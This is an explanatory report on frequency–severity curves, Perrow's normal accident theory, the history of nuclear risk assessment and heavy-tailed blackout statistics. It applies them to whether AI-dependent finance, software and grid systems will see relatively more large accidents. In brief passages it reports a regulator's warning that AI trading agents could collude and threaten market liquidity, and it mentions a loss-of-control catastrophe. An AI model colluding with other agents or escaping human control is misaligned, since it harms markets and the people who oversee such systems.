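# Frequency–severity curves and normal accident theory applied to AI-dependent systems

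## The question and the systems it concerns

A frequency–severity curve shows how many events per year reach or exceed each level of severity. Engineers draw these curves for dams, refineries and nuclear plants, and regulators can use them to see how often to expect an accident that kills at least ten people, or at least a thousand. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, starting from the structure of a technology instead of its accident record. He argued that some systems will have large accidents however well people run them, because their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and a fault in one part spreads to the next before anyone can act.

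Both ideas bear on the open question of whether accidents involving AI come in all sizes, as earthquakes and forest fires do, with AI changing how often the largest ones happen. The alternative is that there is little between small mishaps, such as a chatbot promising a customer the wrong refund, and a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI altogether.

If accidents in AI-dependent systems come in all sizes, an insurer who counts the small and medium ones learns something about the large ones, and a measure that stops faults from spreading is worth having long before anyone fears for civilisation. If almost nothing lies between mishap and catastrophe, even a long record of mishaps is poor evidence about catastrophe. Engineering risk analysis helps because engineers have long had to judge how likely the worst accident is before it happens, using the record of lesser accidents and the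 ways one failure leads to another.

### Four ways a system can depend on AI

An AI-dependent system either relies on AI in normal use to make decisions, write or maintain its software, or run its operations, or must supply and absorb AI computing. Finance, power grids and large computing services all now fit this definition, but in different ways that affect how they fail.

In the plainest case AI takes decisions. A trading program decides what to buy and at what price; a dispatch program decides which power stations should run in the next hour. Much then depends on whether a person stands between the program's output and the action. For UK finance there are good recent figures on this, from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the central bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, a financial regulator. According to DIGIT's *How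 Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI. The 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire also described their AI agents, meaning programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal:

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
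| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. No more than 9% of the surveyed firms expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, including those planning to do so in the coming year. The survey data are self-reported, and the regulators cautioned against comparing them directly with the 75% of firms that used AI in 2024, because the respondents and scope have changed. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

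Software places many trades without human involvement. Older trading algorithms, which follow fixed rules, have sent orders to exchanges this way for decades, including during the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Few people would call those programs AI today, but they are the nearest precedent for how AI traders might affect one another.

AI also writes and repairs software, where adoption has gone much further. Google (2026) reported in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which its engineers then approve, up from 50% the previous autumn. Google is unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the share across the industry remains unmeasured, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The article offers a rough estimate from a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. The 1,149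 technology professionals surveyed estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

Unlike a bad trade, a software flaw can lie dormant for months until an unusual condition triggers it, and by then thousands of organisations may have installed the software. A bank that forbids AI to trade may still run its payments on a database whose latest version an AI largely wrote, perhaps without knowing it.

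Some agents operate the system itself by restarting servers, changing settings and rerouting network traffic. An agent with an administrator's permissions can alter the systems everything else runs on, whereas a pricing model can only return a price. Financial firms have so far been cautious about using such agents. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, also considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

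Finally, AI computing is a load on the electricity grid. The data centres that train and run models can each draw as much electricity as a town, and the grid has to supply them and stay stable if many of them stop drawing power at once. The grid could fail at either task even if every model were working correctly, and AI would then contribute to the accident only as an electrical load.

The definition also excludes links to AI that are only financial. In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee warned that the financing of AI investment, which is growing fast and becoming more opaque, makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. A crash in AI shares could ruin a fund that had never used an AI model. That would be serious, but it would result from a bad investment rather than an accident in an AI-dependent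 system.

### The argument

The case for thinking that AI will make large accidents relatively more common has five premises. People tend to offer them separately. Together they run as follows:

1. AI is entering systems in which failures already spread.
2. It speeds up the steps in these systems and makes their interactions harder to foresee.
3. Many operators rely on a few models, so their errors coincide.
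4. Firms take the savings from automation as thinner margins.
5. Safeguards do not keep pace.

Therefore large accidents become more frequent relative to small ones.

The claim that failures already spread is about the systems to which AI is being added, and would be true even if AI were flawless. A cascade is a sequence in which each failure raises the chance of the next. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), a report on a run of outages at American companies in November 2026, quotes Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, who calls cascading failures "a decades-old phenomenon". Fong-Jones means this as a reason to doubt that AI was to blame, but it is consistent with the five-premise argument. If failures could already spread before AI arrived, AI could make cascades more likely without introducing a new way of failing, by causing more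 initial faults or removing some of the safeguards that used to stop them.

The premise combines speed and unforeseen interaction, but someone could reasonably believe that AI speeds things up and deny that it makes them harder to understand. Perrow uses "tight coupling" to mean a lack of time, buffers or substitutes between steps. For example, the Financial Policy Committee suggests that if AI agents move deposits and investments faster, banks and regulators may have less time to respond to outflows. Perrow uses "interactive complexity" to mean that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Agents at different institutions might all react to similar information, or to each other, and Business Quarter notes that this could cause trouble even when each system is pursuing the objective its owners intended.

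Breeden applies the claim that errors coincide to markets, where agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, that trading agents could also collude and threaten liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers. On concentration, the UK survey found that outside suppliers account for 53% of the AI systems that firms class as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and that three providers hold 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships.

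Firms can share a supplier without sharing a model. An outage at a cloud provider stops its customers at the same time, whereas a hundred traders using one model may all keep running and make the same mistake. The survey percentages are evidence of exposure to such outages, but they don't show how many firms would make the same mistake at the same time.

The premise about thinner margins concerns managers' choices more than the technology. Suppose automation lets three people do the work of five in a control room. The company could keep all five, with two in reserve for emergencies, or it could keep only three. Slack is the spare capacity, time, staff and checks that absorb a disturbance, and the premise is that firms usually convert it into savings. David Woods, a professor emeritus of systems engineering at Ohio State University, put the complaint bluntly to Walker: "We're cutting out the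 cross checks, we're cutting out the tests". He was talking about complex systems in general, which companies push to run faster and cheaper, and AI is only one of the ways they do it.

The premise is that safeguards may improve every year and still fall behind. Breeden observed that regulators did not build their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human to oversee an agent's every action is unlikely to be realistic. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms that answered the full survey have company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Software development has a similar problem. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. Its publisher, CircleCI, which sells the service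 that performs such runs, found that AI has made it easier than ever to start new work, but that reviewing and validating the results has not become nearly as easy.

In the conclusion, "more frequent relative to small ones" refers to proportions. A payments network might have 100 failures a year that cost at least £10,000, one of which costs at least £10 million. If AI doubles both numbers, the network becomes more dangerous, but the ratio stays at 100 to one, so the curve moves up and keeps its shape. If AI doubles only the number of failures costing at least £10 million, the ratio falls to about 50 to one, which is the kind of change the argument predicts.

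The ratio could also reach 50 to one if AI prevented half of the small failures and left the single large one as likely as before. Large accidents would then be more frequent relative to small ones, even though everybody would be better off. To judge whether AI has made a system more dangerous, one therefore has to know the number of large accidents as well as the ratio.

### Two replies

The first reply is that AI also finds faults and speeds recovery. Despite her warnings, Breeden says that the new tools strengthen resilience against cyberattack when defenders use them, and that AI is uncovering many vulnerabilities that firms can then patch. She adds that patching in a hurry can itself cause disruption. Ordinary software work also shows signs of recovery. Confident Commit reports that at the start of 2026 AI-generated code was overwhelming the systems that test and release software. By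 August, the success rate of test runs on the main branch, the shared version from which teams release, had risen from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken main branches sooner.

People who make this reply can grant that AI introduces new faults, as long as it removes faults, or shortens their effects, at least as fast as it adds them. But this defeats the argument about large accidents only if the benefit extends to the rare failures that spread, as well as the everyday ones that a test run catches. A tool that repairs a thousand small bugs but misses the one that takes down a continent's payments would produce the same lopsided improvement as in the payments example.

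The other reply is that the harm such systems can do is bounded. An exchange can halt trading, a failed grid can be restarted with effort, and users of a computing service mostly lose time and money during an outage. On this view, each kind of event has a limit to the harm it can do, and for finance and infrastructure that limit is far below the catastrophes that people fear most from AI. In the November report, the Financial Policy Committee judged that, despite some amplification within markets, spillovers across markets had been limited and the UK financial system had been resilient. The shocks it considered came from war in the Middle East, worries about government debt and changing expectations of AI companies' earnings. This is an example of a financial system containing a disturbance, but not one caused by a failure of AI.

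Someone who gives this reply could still accept all five premises and the conclusion. Large accidents might become relatively more common but never exceed a size that societies have survived many times. Both answers to the original question would then be partly right, because accidents in AI-dependent systems would come in all sizes up to that bound, and the worst of them would fall far short of total catastrophe.

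## Frequency–severity curves

The payments network with 100 failures a year costing at least £10,000, and one costing at least £10 million, gives two points on a frequency–severity curve. When severity is the number of deaths, N, engineers call this an F–N curve, where F(N) is the number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. An accident that kills 10,000 people therefore counts towards F(10) as well as F(10,000), so the curve can only stay level or fall as N grows. F(1) is the yearly number of all fatal accidents.

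Engineers usually draw both axes on logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten. On an ordinary axis running to 100,000 deaths, every accident killing fewer than 1,000 people would sit in the first hundredth of the width. But a gap that looks small on a logarithmic graph may be a fivefold difference.

TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, builds a curve from two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year; the other kills 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. F(N) is therefore 0.011 for every N from 1 to 10, since either accident would kill at least N people, and 0.001 from 11 to 100. Adding up F(N) over all values of N gives (10 × 0.011) + (90 × 0.001) = 0.2, the expected number of deaths per year. The sum works for any curve because an accident that kills N people is counted N times, once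 in each of F(1) through F(N). The same construction works for money or hours of lost service.

### How a curve can change

Suppose F(N) = 1/N up to 1,000 deaths, and no accident kills more. On average there is one fatal accident a year, one that kills at least ten people every ten years, and one that kills 1,000 every thousand years. The expected number of deaths a year is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

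Now suppose F(N) = N^-0.7, with the same limit of 1,000. F(1) is still 1, so there are as many fatal accidents as before, but the expected number of deaths is about 24 a year. Accidents that kill at least ten people are twice as frequent as under the first curve, those that kill at least 100 are four times as frequent, and those that kill 1,000 are eight times as frequent. Accidents with 100 or more deaths now account for 72% of all deaths, compared with 44% under the first curve.

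On logarithmic axes both curves are straight lines, and the second slopes down less steeply. That is one of five ways in which a curve can change, and the same starting point serves to compare them:

| Change to the curve | Example | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/N up to 1,000 deaths | 7.5 |
| It rises | 2/N up to 1,000 | 15 |
| It tilts | N^-0.7 up to 1,000 | 24 |
| It extends to larger sizes | 1/N up to 10,000 | 9.8 |
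| Something cuts it off | 1/N up to 100 | 5.2 |
| It gains a separate bump | 1/N up to 1,000, plus an event that kills 100,000 once in 10,000 years | 17.5 |

A technology that causes more faults of every size raises the curve, and one that helps faults spread makes it less steep. A safeguard that stops every accident from growing past a certain size cuts the curve off there. The bump is named for how it looks on a graph that shows each size separately. On an F–N curve it looks like a shelf. The line stays level at one event in 10,000 years from 1,000 to 100,000 deaths, then drops.

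According to the five-premise argument about AI, large accidents will become more frequent relative to small ones, which could happen through a tilt, an extension or a bump in the curve. The reply that harm in finance and infrastructure is bounded is a claim about where the curve ends. Anyone who expects only small mishaps and a loss-of-control catastrophe, with little in between, expects a curve with a bump.

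These changes are hard to detect from experience. Over twenty years, an observer would expect two accidents with at least ten deaths under the first curve and four under the tilted one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The extended curve is identical to the original up to 1,000 deaths, so an observer would typically wait centuries for an accident large enough to distinguish them. The bump adds more expected deaths than all the other accidents combined, but it raises F(1) by only one part in 10,000.

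### From credible accidents to probabilities

Nuclear engineers had to estimate a curve for accidents that had never happened. At first, designers and regulators drew up a set of design-basis accidents, events they judged credible, without using frequencies. Each plant needed safety features that could handle these accidents. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the loss of outside power as an example of a credible event. A meteor strike was possible but not credible, so designers could ignore it.

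This approach needs no data on rare events, but it sorts accidents into two groups without estimating how often any of them happen. It can also draw attention to big, obvious failures. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) reports that in the 1960s General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, argued that the official list overlooked small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident.

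Early attempts to estimate the probability of nuclear accidents went badly. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. For an update in the mid-1960s, one calculation found that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, or up to twice a year among 1,000 reactors. Another put the chance between one in 100 million and one in ten million billion. The Commission's staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

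In 1966, experts reviewing two large reactors recognised that a melting core might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public. Regulators had counted on containment to hold in every case, and now had to argue instead that a disaster was possible but very unlikely.

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, disliked the arbitrariness of design-basis accidents. In 1967 he drew a limit line on a graph of the frequency of radioactive releases against their size, according to Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. He measured releases in curies of iodine-131, one of the most dangerous substances that escape from a damaged reactor, and aimed for fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year. The line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic axes, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times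 as rare, compared with ten times as rare for a slope of −1. Wellock explains that Farmer chose the steeper line because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Later British papers returned the slope to −1.

Farmer's line is a forerunner of the F–N curve. He set a limit on the frequency of each accident separately, rather than on the combined frequency of all accidents of a given size or larger. He also measured severity by the size of the release rather than the number of deaths, which would depend on how many people lived nearby.

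A limit line is useful only to someone who can estimate the frequencies. One tool for estimating them is the fault tree, which Bell Labs developed in 1962 for American ballistic missiles. It starts from a failure, such as the loss of cooling water, and works back through combinations of causes until it reaches parts whose failure rates engineers know. An event tree works forwards from an initial fault and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 attempts, the branch where both fail has a frequency of one in a million per year.

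Multiplying like this is safe only if the failures are independent. Two independent pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts will fail together once in 10,000. But if a maintenance error also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about eleven times as often. This is a common-cause failure, and estimates can differ greatly depending on how analysts treat it. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the American regulators, allowed for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect and estimated that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. General Electric estimated the probability that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Wellock notes that a manufacturing defect of the kind Epler had in mind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

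### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to apply these methods to whole power stations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400, in 1975. About 60 people worked on it over three years. They studied two reactors, estimated the risk from the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980, and compared their F–N curves with those for events such as dam failures, air crashes and earthquakes.

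The Reactor Safety Study's executive summary stated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause large numbers of deaths. The nuclear curves included only deaths soon after an accident, not those from later cancers. A note beneath the curves stated that the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

Critics thought this far too confident, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which by then regulated reactors, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called fault and event trees the best tool available where the data were adequate. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed the error margins were much too narrow because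 the data were thin, some of the statistics were doubtful and the study team could not quantify common-cause failures.

The electricity industry's research institute had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reports general agreement with the Lewis group on most issues, but concludes that any underestimate of risk in the study was by a factor of less than four and that the study more likely overestimated the risk.

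The Commission agreed with its reviewers. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the Commission withdrew all endorsement of the executive summary and called the overall risk estimate unreliable. Staff could still use the calculations to compare one design or accident sequence with another, as long as they took account of the criticisms, but they were to be wary of absolute estimates far below anything experience could confirm.

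Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant that its operators misunderstood. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important routes to a meltdown, and had found the largest pipe breaks less important than people had thought. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the agency's historian, the commissions that examined the accident called for greater use of risk assessment. By 1982, the agency's chairman considered risk assessment important to licensing, new designs and inspections.

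The accident bore out the study's ranking of dangers but could not confirm the 10,000-to-one comparison, because one meltdown that gave the public no significant dose of radiation is weak evidence about how often reactors will kill hundreds of people.

### Criterion lines

Regulators judge whether a risk is acceptable by drawing a criterion line on the same graph as its F–N curve and checking whether the curve stays below the line. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria* describes F–N charts as the most widely used criteria among authorities that explicitly weigh risk in decisions about dams.

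The line usually has the form F(N) = C/N^a, where C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person and a sets how quickly the limit falls as accidents get larger. If a = 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times as rare. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter on acceptable risk, calls this risk-neutral. If a = 2, the accident must be 100 times as rare. A regulator who chooses this steeper line treats 1,000 deaths in one accident as worse than 1,000 separate deaths.

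Høj calculates in *F-N Criterion lines* that the steeper line (a = 2) gives each death in an accident that kills 100 people 100 times the weight of a single death. If preventing a single death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, preventing that accident is worth 70 billion instead of 700 million. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents directly instead of accounting for them through the slope.

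Britain and the Netherlands set different limits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people have an estimated frequency above one in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended this single point into a line with a slope of −1, which gives C = 0.01. The Dutch line for industrial installations has C = 0.001 and a = 2.

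| Deaths, at least | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a billion years |

The limits differ less in practice than they do in the table. Risks above the British line are intolerable, but companies must still reduce risks below it where that is reasonably practicable. Dutch authorities use their line as a reference. They may allow a site to exceed it if they give reasons, and they must also justify accepting a risk below it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, add that such criteria cover all of a site's hazards together, so a company has to adapt them before judging a single accident scenario. If ten possible accidents of the same size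 each just met the limit, their combined frequency would be ten times the limit.

Evans and Verlander (1997) raised a deeper objection in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, arguing that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. The unreasonable ones arise because the verdict depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it most. For example, if the limit is 0.01/N, a system whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 10,000 years just meets it, with 0.01 expected deaths a year. A system whose curve follows the limit from 1 to 1,000 deaths also just meets it, but with 0.075 expected deaths a year, as Høj points out. The factor of 7.5 is the same sum as in the example above.

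*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates the inconsistency with two systems, each subject to the limit 1/N. One has an accident that kills ten people every ten years, the other has an accident that kills 100 people every hundred years, and each just meets its limit. If a regulator assesses them as one system, the limit should double to 2/N. Accidents that kill at least ten people then have a combined frequency of 0.11 a year, which is 55% of the limit of 0.2. The two barely tolerable systems have become one comfortably tolerable system, although neither has changed and together they still kill two people a year on average. If the regulator leaves the limit at 1/N, the combined system fails, because 0.11 is more than 0.1.

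Evans and Verlander propose that regulators minimise expected harm instead. HSE defends its criteria only modestly, as guidelines for people with common sense, and says that F–N curves, despite their drawbacks, have proved "a helpful tool if used sensibly". It also objects in principle to relying on costs and benefits alone, because such a rule sets no upper limit on risk, and HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely. Griesmeyer and Okrent make the related point that a society can usually plan for steady yearly losses, whereas a catastrophe may test its ability to recover.

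Evans and Verlander seem to be right to object to the line as a rule for decisions, since whether a site is judged safe should not depend on where its boundary is drawn. HSE moved some way towards their position when it preferred expected deaths in its later guidance, because research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents. But their objection does not apply to the curve as a description of how often accidents of each size occur. An average of 7.5 deaths a year could mean similar numbers of deaths each year or a rare disaster, and only the curve distinguishes them.

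### Accidents nobody listed

A calculated curve is a sum over the accident sequences that the analysts thought of. Errors in failure rates can push it up or down, but a missing sequence always makes it too low. The effect is worst for the largest accidents. Small accidents happen often enough for the record to reveal sequences the analysts missed, but the calculated frequency of a disaster may be so low that a single missing sequence contributes far more than all the listed ones. If the listed sequences add up to one disaster in a million years, and an unlisted one causes a disaster every 10,000 years, the true frequency is about 100 times the calculated one.

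Nuclear engineers struggled early on to identify every way a reactor could fail. In 1953 General Electric's staff tried to calculate the probability of disaster at the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium for weapons. Bartel recounts that after eight months they recognised they could not get realistic answers, partly because they had difficulty imagining all the possible paths to failure. Stephen Hanauer, the government adviser who recruited Rasmussen, had also doubted that probability analysis could give adequate assurance that every failure mode had been considered. The Lewis group later found that Rasmussen's team had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires or human error, and had considered only accidents that began with the reactor at full power.

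Operating experience cannot quickly show whether a list of accident sequences is complete. Around 1970, the American regulators' staff adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million years of reactor operation, and no more than one in ten million years from any single sequence. Wellock points out that confirming the smaller figure with confidence would take generations of operation.

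The best evidence on the other side comes from Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group. According to Bartel, Budnitz said 40 years later that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were more or less right. This suggests that a careful team can list most of the important accident sequences in a well-understood machine, even on a first attempt. But reactor designs change slowly, which gave engineers decades to look for omissions. The software in an AI-dependent system may change every week, so a list of its failure sequences could be out of date before anyone has finished checking it.

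## Heavy tails and the cascades that produce them

Even when nobody can list every way a system might fail, analysts can estimate how often its largest accidents will happen by fitting a curve to the smaller accidents on record and extending it. The estimate depends mostly on how fast the curve falls in the tail, the part of the distribution that holds the largest and rarest events.

Suppose that one failure in ten exceeds size 10, in some unit of harm. If the tail is exponential, the share of failures above a given size falls tenfold with every further 10 units, so one in 100 exceeds size 20 and one in ten billion exceeds size 100. If the tail follows a power law, the chance of exceeding size x falls as x^-α, where α is the tail exponent. With α = 1, one failure in 20 exceeds size 20 and one in 100 exceeds size 100. The two curves agree at size 10 but differ by a factor of 100 million at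 size 100. Yet 30 failures would on average include 0.3 above size 20 under the exponential curve and 1.5 under the power law, so a record of that length could easily be too short to distinguish them.

The two curves also differ in how likely an accident is to double in size. Under a power law, the chance is 2^-α, or one half when α = 1, however large the accident already is. Under the exponential curve above, the chance falls from 1 in 10 for an accident of size 10 to 1 in 100 for an accident of size 20. A tail is heavy if it thins more slowly than an exponential, and a smaller α makes a power-law tail heavier.

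### What the exponent does to totals

When α = 1, accidents between sizes 100 and 1,000 are a tenth as common as those between 10 and 100 but ten times as severe on average, so every tenfold band of sizes adds the same expected harm. When α = 1.2, each band adds 63% as much as the band below it, and when α = 0.8, each adds 158% as much.

If α is greater than 1, the average accident is α/(α − 1) times the size of the smallest. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite unless something limits the size of an accident. The table gives the mean as a multiple of the smallest accident, assuming that accidents that would have exceeded the limit stop at it.

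| α | Bound at 1,000 times the smallest | Bound at 1,000,000 times | No bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 14.8 | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 15.9 | 75.2 | Infinite |

The exact position of the upper bound on harm hardly matters when the tail is light. But at α = 0.8, raising the bound from 1,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the average harm by almost five, even though all but 0.4% of accidents stay the same size. So even if harm in finance and infrastructure has a limit, the size of that limit matters most if the tail is heavy, and it is the quantity we can learn least about from the ordinary accident record.

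### The blackout record

Blackouts have a long public record. American utilities have to report, among other events, any uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts (MW) for more than 15 minutes and any outage that cuts off more than 50,000 customers for an hour. One megawatt serves about 300 customers on average.

Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, studied the 427 North American blackouts that NERC, the industry's reliability council, listed for 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days. They measured size by power lost, customers affected and energy not delivered. All three measures had power-law tails, with α between 0.3 and 1.0. (Many papers quote the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one; the figures here are all converted to α.) Weather triggered about half of the blackouts, but excluding those did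 not noticeably change the distribution.

The same group later analysed a longer record, with data up to 2006, in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016). They corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts and analysed the eastern and western grids separately. *Large Blackouts in North America*, by Hines, Apt and Talukdar, covered the same years but scaled each blackout to the demand and population of 2000, so that growth would not make recent blackouts look larger.

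| Blackouts, 1984–2006 | α for power lost | α for customers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Western grid | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Eastern grid | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| All North America | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| All North America, adjusted for growth (Hines and colleagues) | 1.2 | 1.14 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value below which the mean becomes infinite in theory. Their uncertainties are around 0.1, and the eastern estimate for power lost comes from a poor fit. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) collects estimates from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China that range from 0.6 to 0.9, so the tails there look at least as heavy.

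Carreras, Newman and Dobson estimated the risk of blackouts on the western grid by multiplying probability by cost. They assumed that larger blackouts also last longer, so that cost grows as the 1.5th power of the load lost. On that assumption, blackouts above 1,000 MW together carried almost twelve times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. With cost proportional to the load lost, the ratio fell to about 2.7.

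The lower figure seems safer. Hines and colleagues found no significant correlation between a blackout's size and its duration, although utilities record durations poorly. The large category is also wider, since it runs up to the largest western blackout on record, at 30,390 MW. With α = 1 and proportional costs, this extra width alone would give a ratio of 1.5. So the data support the claim that large blackouts matter more than medium ones, but they give little indication of how much more.

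A short record usually makes a heavy-tailed system look safer than it is. Carreras and colleagues put the average blackout above 100 MW in the western grid at about 1,500 MW. To see how far averages would vary, they drew 200,000 simulated blackouts from the historical distribution. Most years contain no very large blackouts, so the average for a single year is below 1,000 MW in two years out of three. Even a ten-year average falls within 500 MW of the true mean only slightly more than half the time. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the entire western grid, about 150,000 MW, raised the estimated risk from large blackouts almost fivefold under the researchers' preferred cost assumption.

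Extending the curve to larger events is just as uncertain. Hines and colleagues calculated the size of blackout that North America should expect once in 100 years, as engineers do for floods, and got 186,000 MW, about three times the largest blackout in their data. The estimate may be right, but it assumes that the straight line on logarithmic axes continues beyond the largest blackout observed.

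Other curves could also fit. For example, in a lognormal distribution the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, so the tail bends gradually downwards on logarithmic axes. Over a tenfold or hundredfold range of sizes, this can look much like a straight line, and the two curves differ clearly only at sizes for which data are missing. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), tested 24 data sets previously described as power laws and found only one, the frequency of words in English, truly convincing. A power law fit American blackouts better than an exponential did, but not by enough for the result to be reliable. *Self-Organized Criticality in Solar and Stellar Flares* (2019) points out that this blackout data set has only 210 events, too few to reveal small departures from a power law.

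With their larger data set, Hines and colleagues found that a power law fit well. A Weibull distribution, a flexible relative of the exponential, fit much worse and failed to predict the largest blackouts. This is fairly strong evidence for a heavy tail in North America, but it does not distinguish the power law from other heavy-tailed curves. The evidence for Europe is weaker. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) reports only moderate support for a power law on two of three measures of size, and the power law accounted for a negligible share of the events.

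*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) cites exponents that correspond to an α of about 0.6 for deaths in wars and terrorist attacks, and 0.5 to 0.8 for natural disasters. These tails are heavier than those in most estimates for North American blackouts, though deaths and megawatts are different measures of size. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman found that a power law with a cut-off fits earthquakes and forest fires, the usual examples of events that come in all sizes, clearly better than a pure power law. Event sizes can therefore span a wide range and still have a limit.

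### Cascades as branching processes

Dobson and colleagues attribute the heavy tail of blackout sizes to cascades. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines, which may overload some of them. If lines failed independently, a large blackout would need many failures to coincide, and the tail would be exponential.

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, λ on average. One initial failure therefore leads, on average, to λ failures in the next stage, λ² in the stage after that, and so on. If λ is less than 1, the mean total number of failures is 1 + λ + λ² + ... = 1/(1 − λ).

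The distribution of totals follows a power law with α = 0.5 up to a certain size, then falls off exponentially. The third column below gives that size, calculated with Dobson and colleagues' formula, 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ). The last column assumes that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random counts.

| λ | Mean total failures | Size where the exponential fall begins | Share of cascades with at least 100 failures |
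|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 in 60 billion |
| 0.8 | 5 | 43 | 1 in 700 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 770 | 1 in 24 |

As λ rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the mean cascade size grows fourfold, while cascades of 100 or more failures become 29 times as frequent. As λ approaches 1, the mean grows without limit and the exponential fall begins at ever larger sizes, leaving a pure power law at λ = 1, the critical point. Above 1, a cascade may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until nothing is left to fail. At λ = 1.1, about 18% of cascades would never stop on their own.

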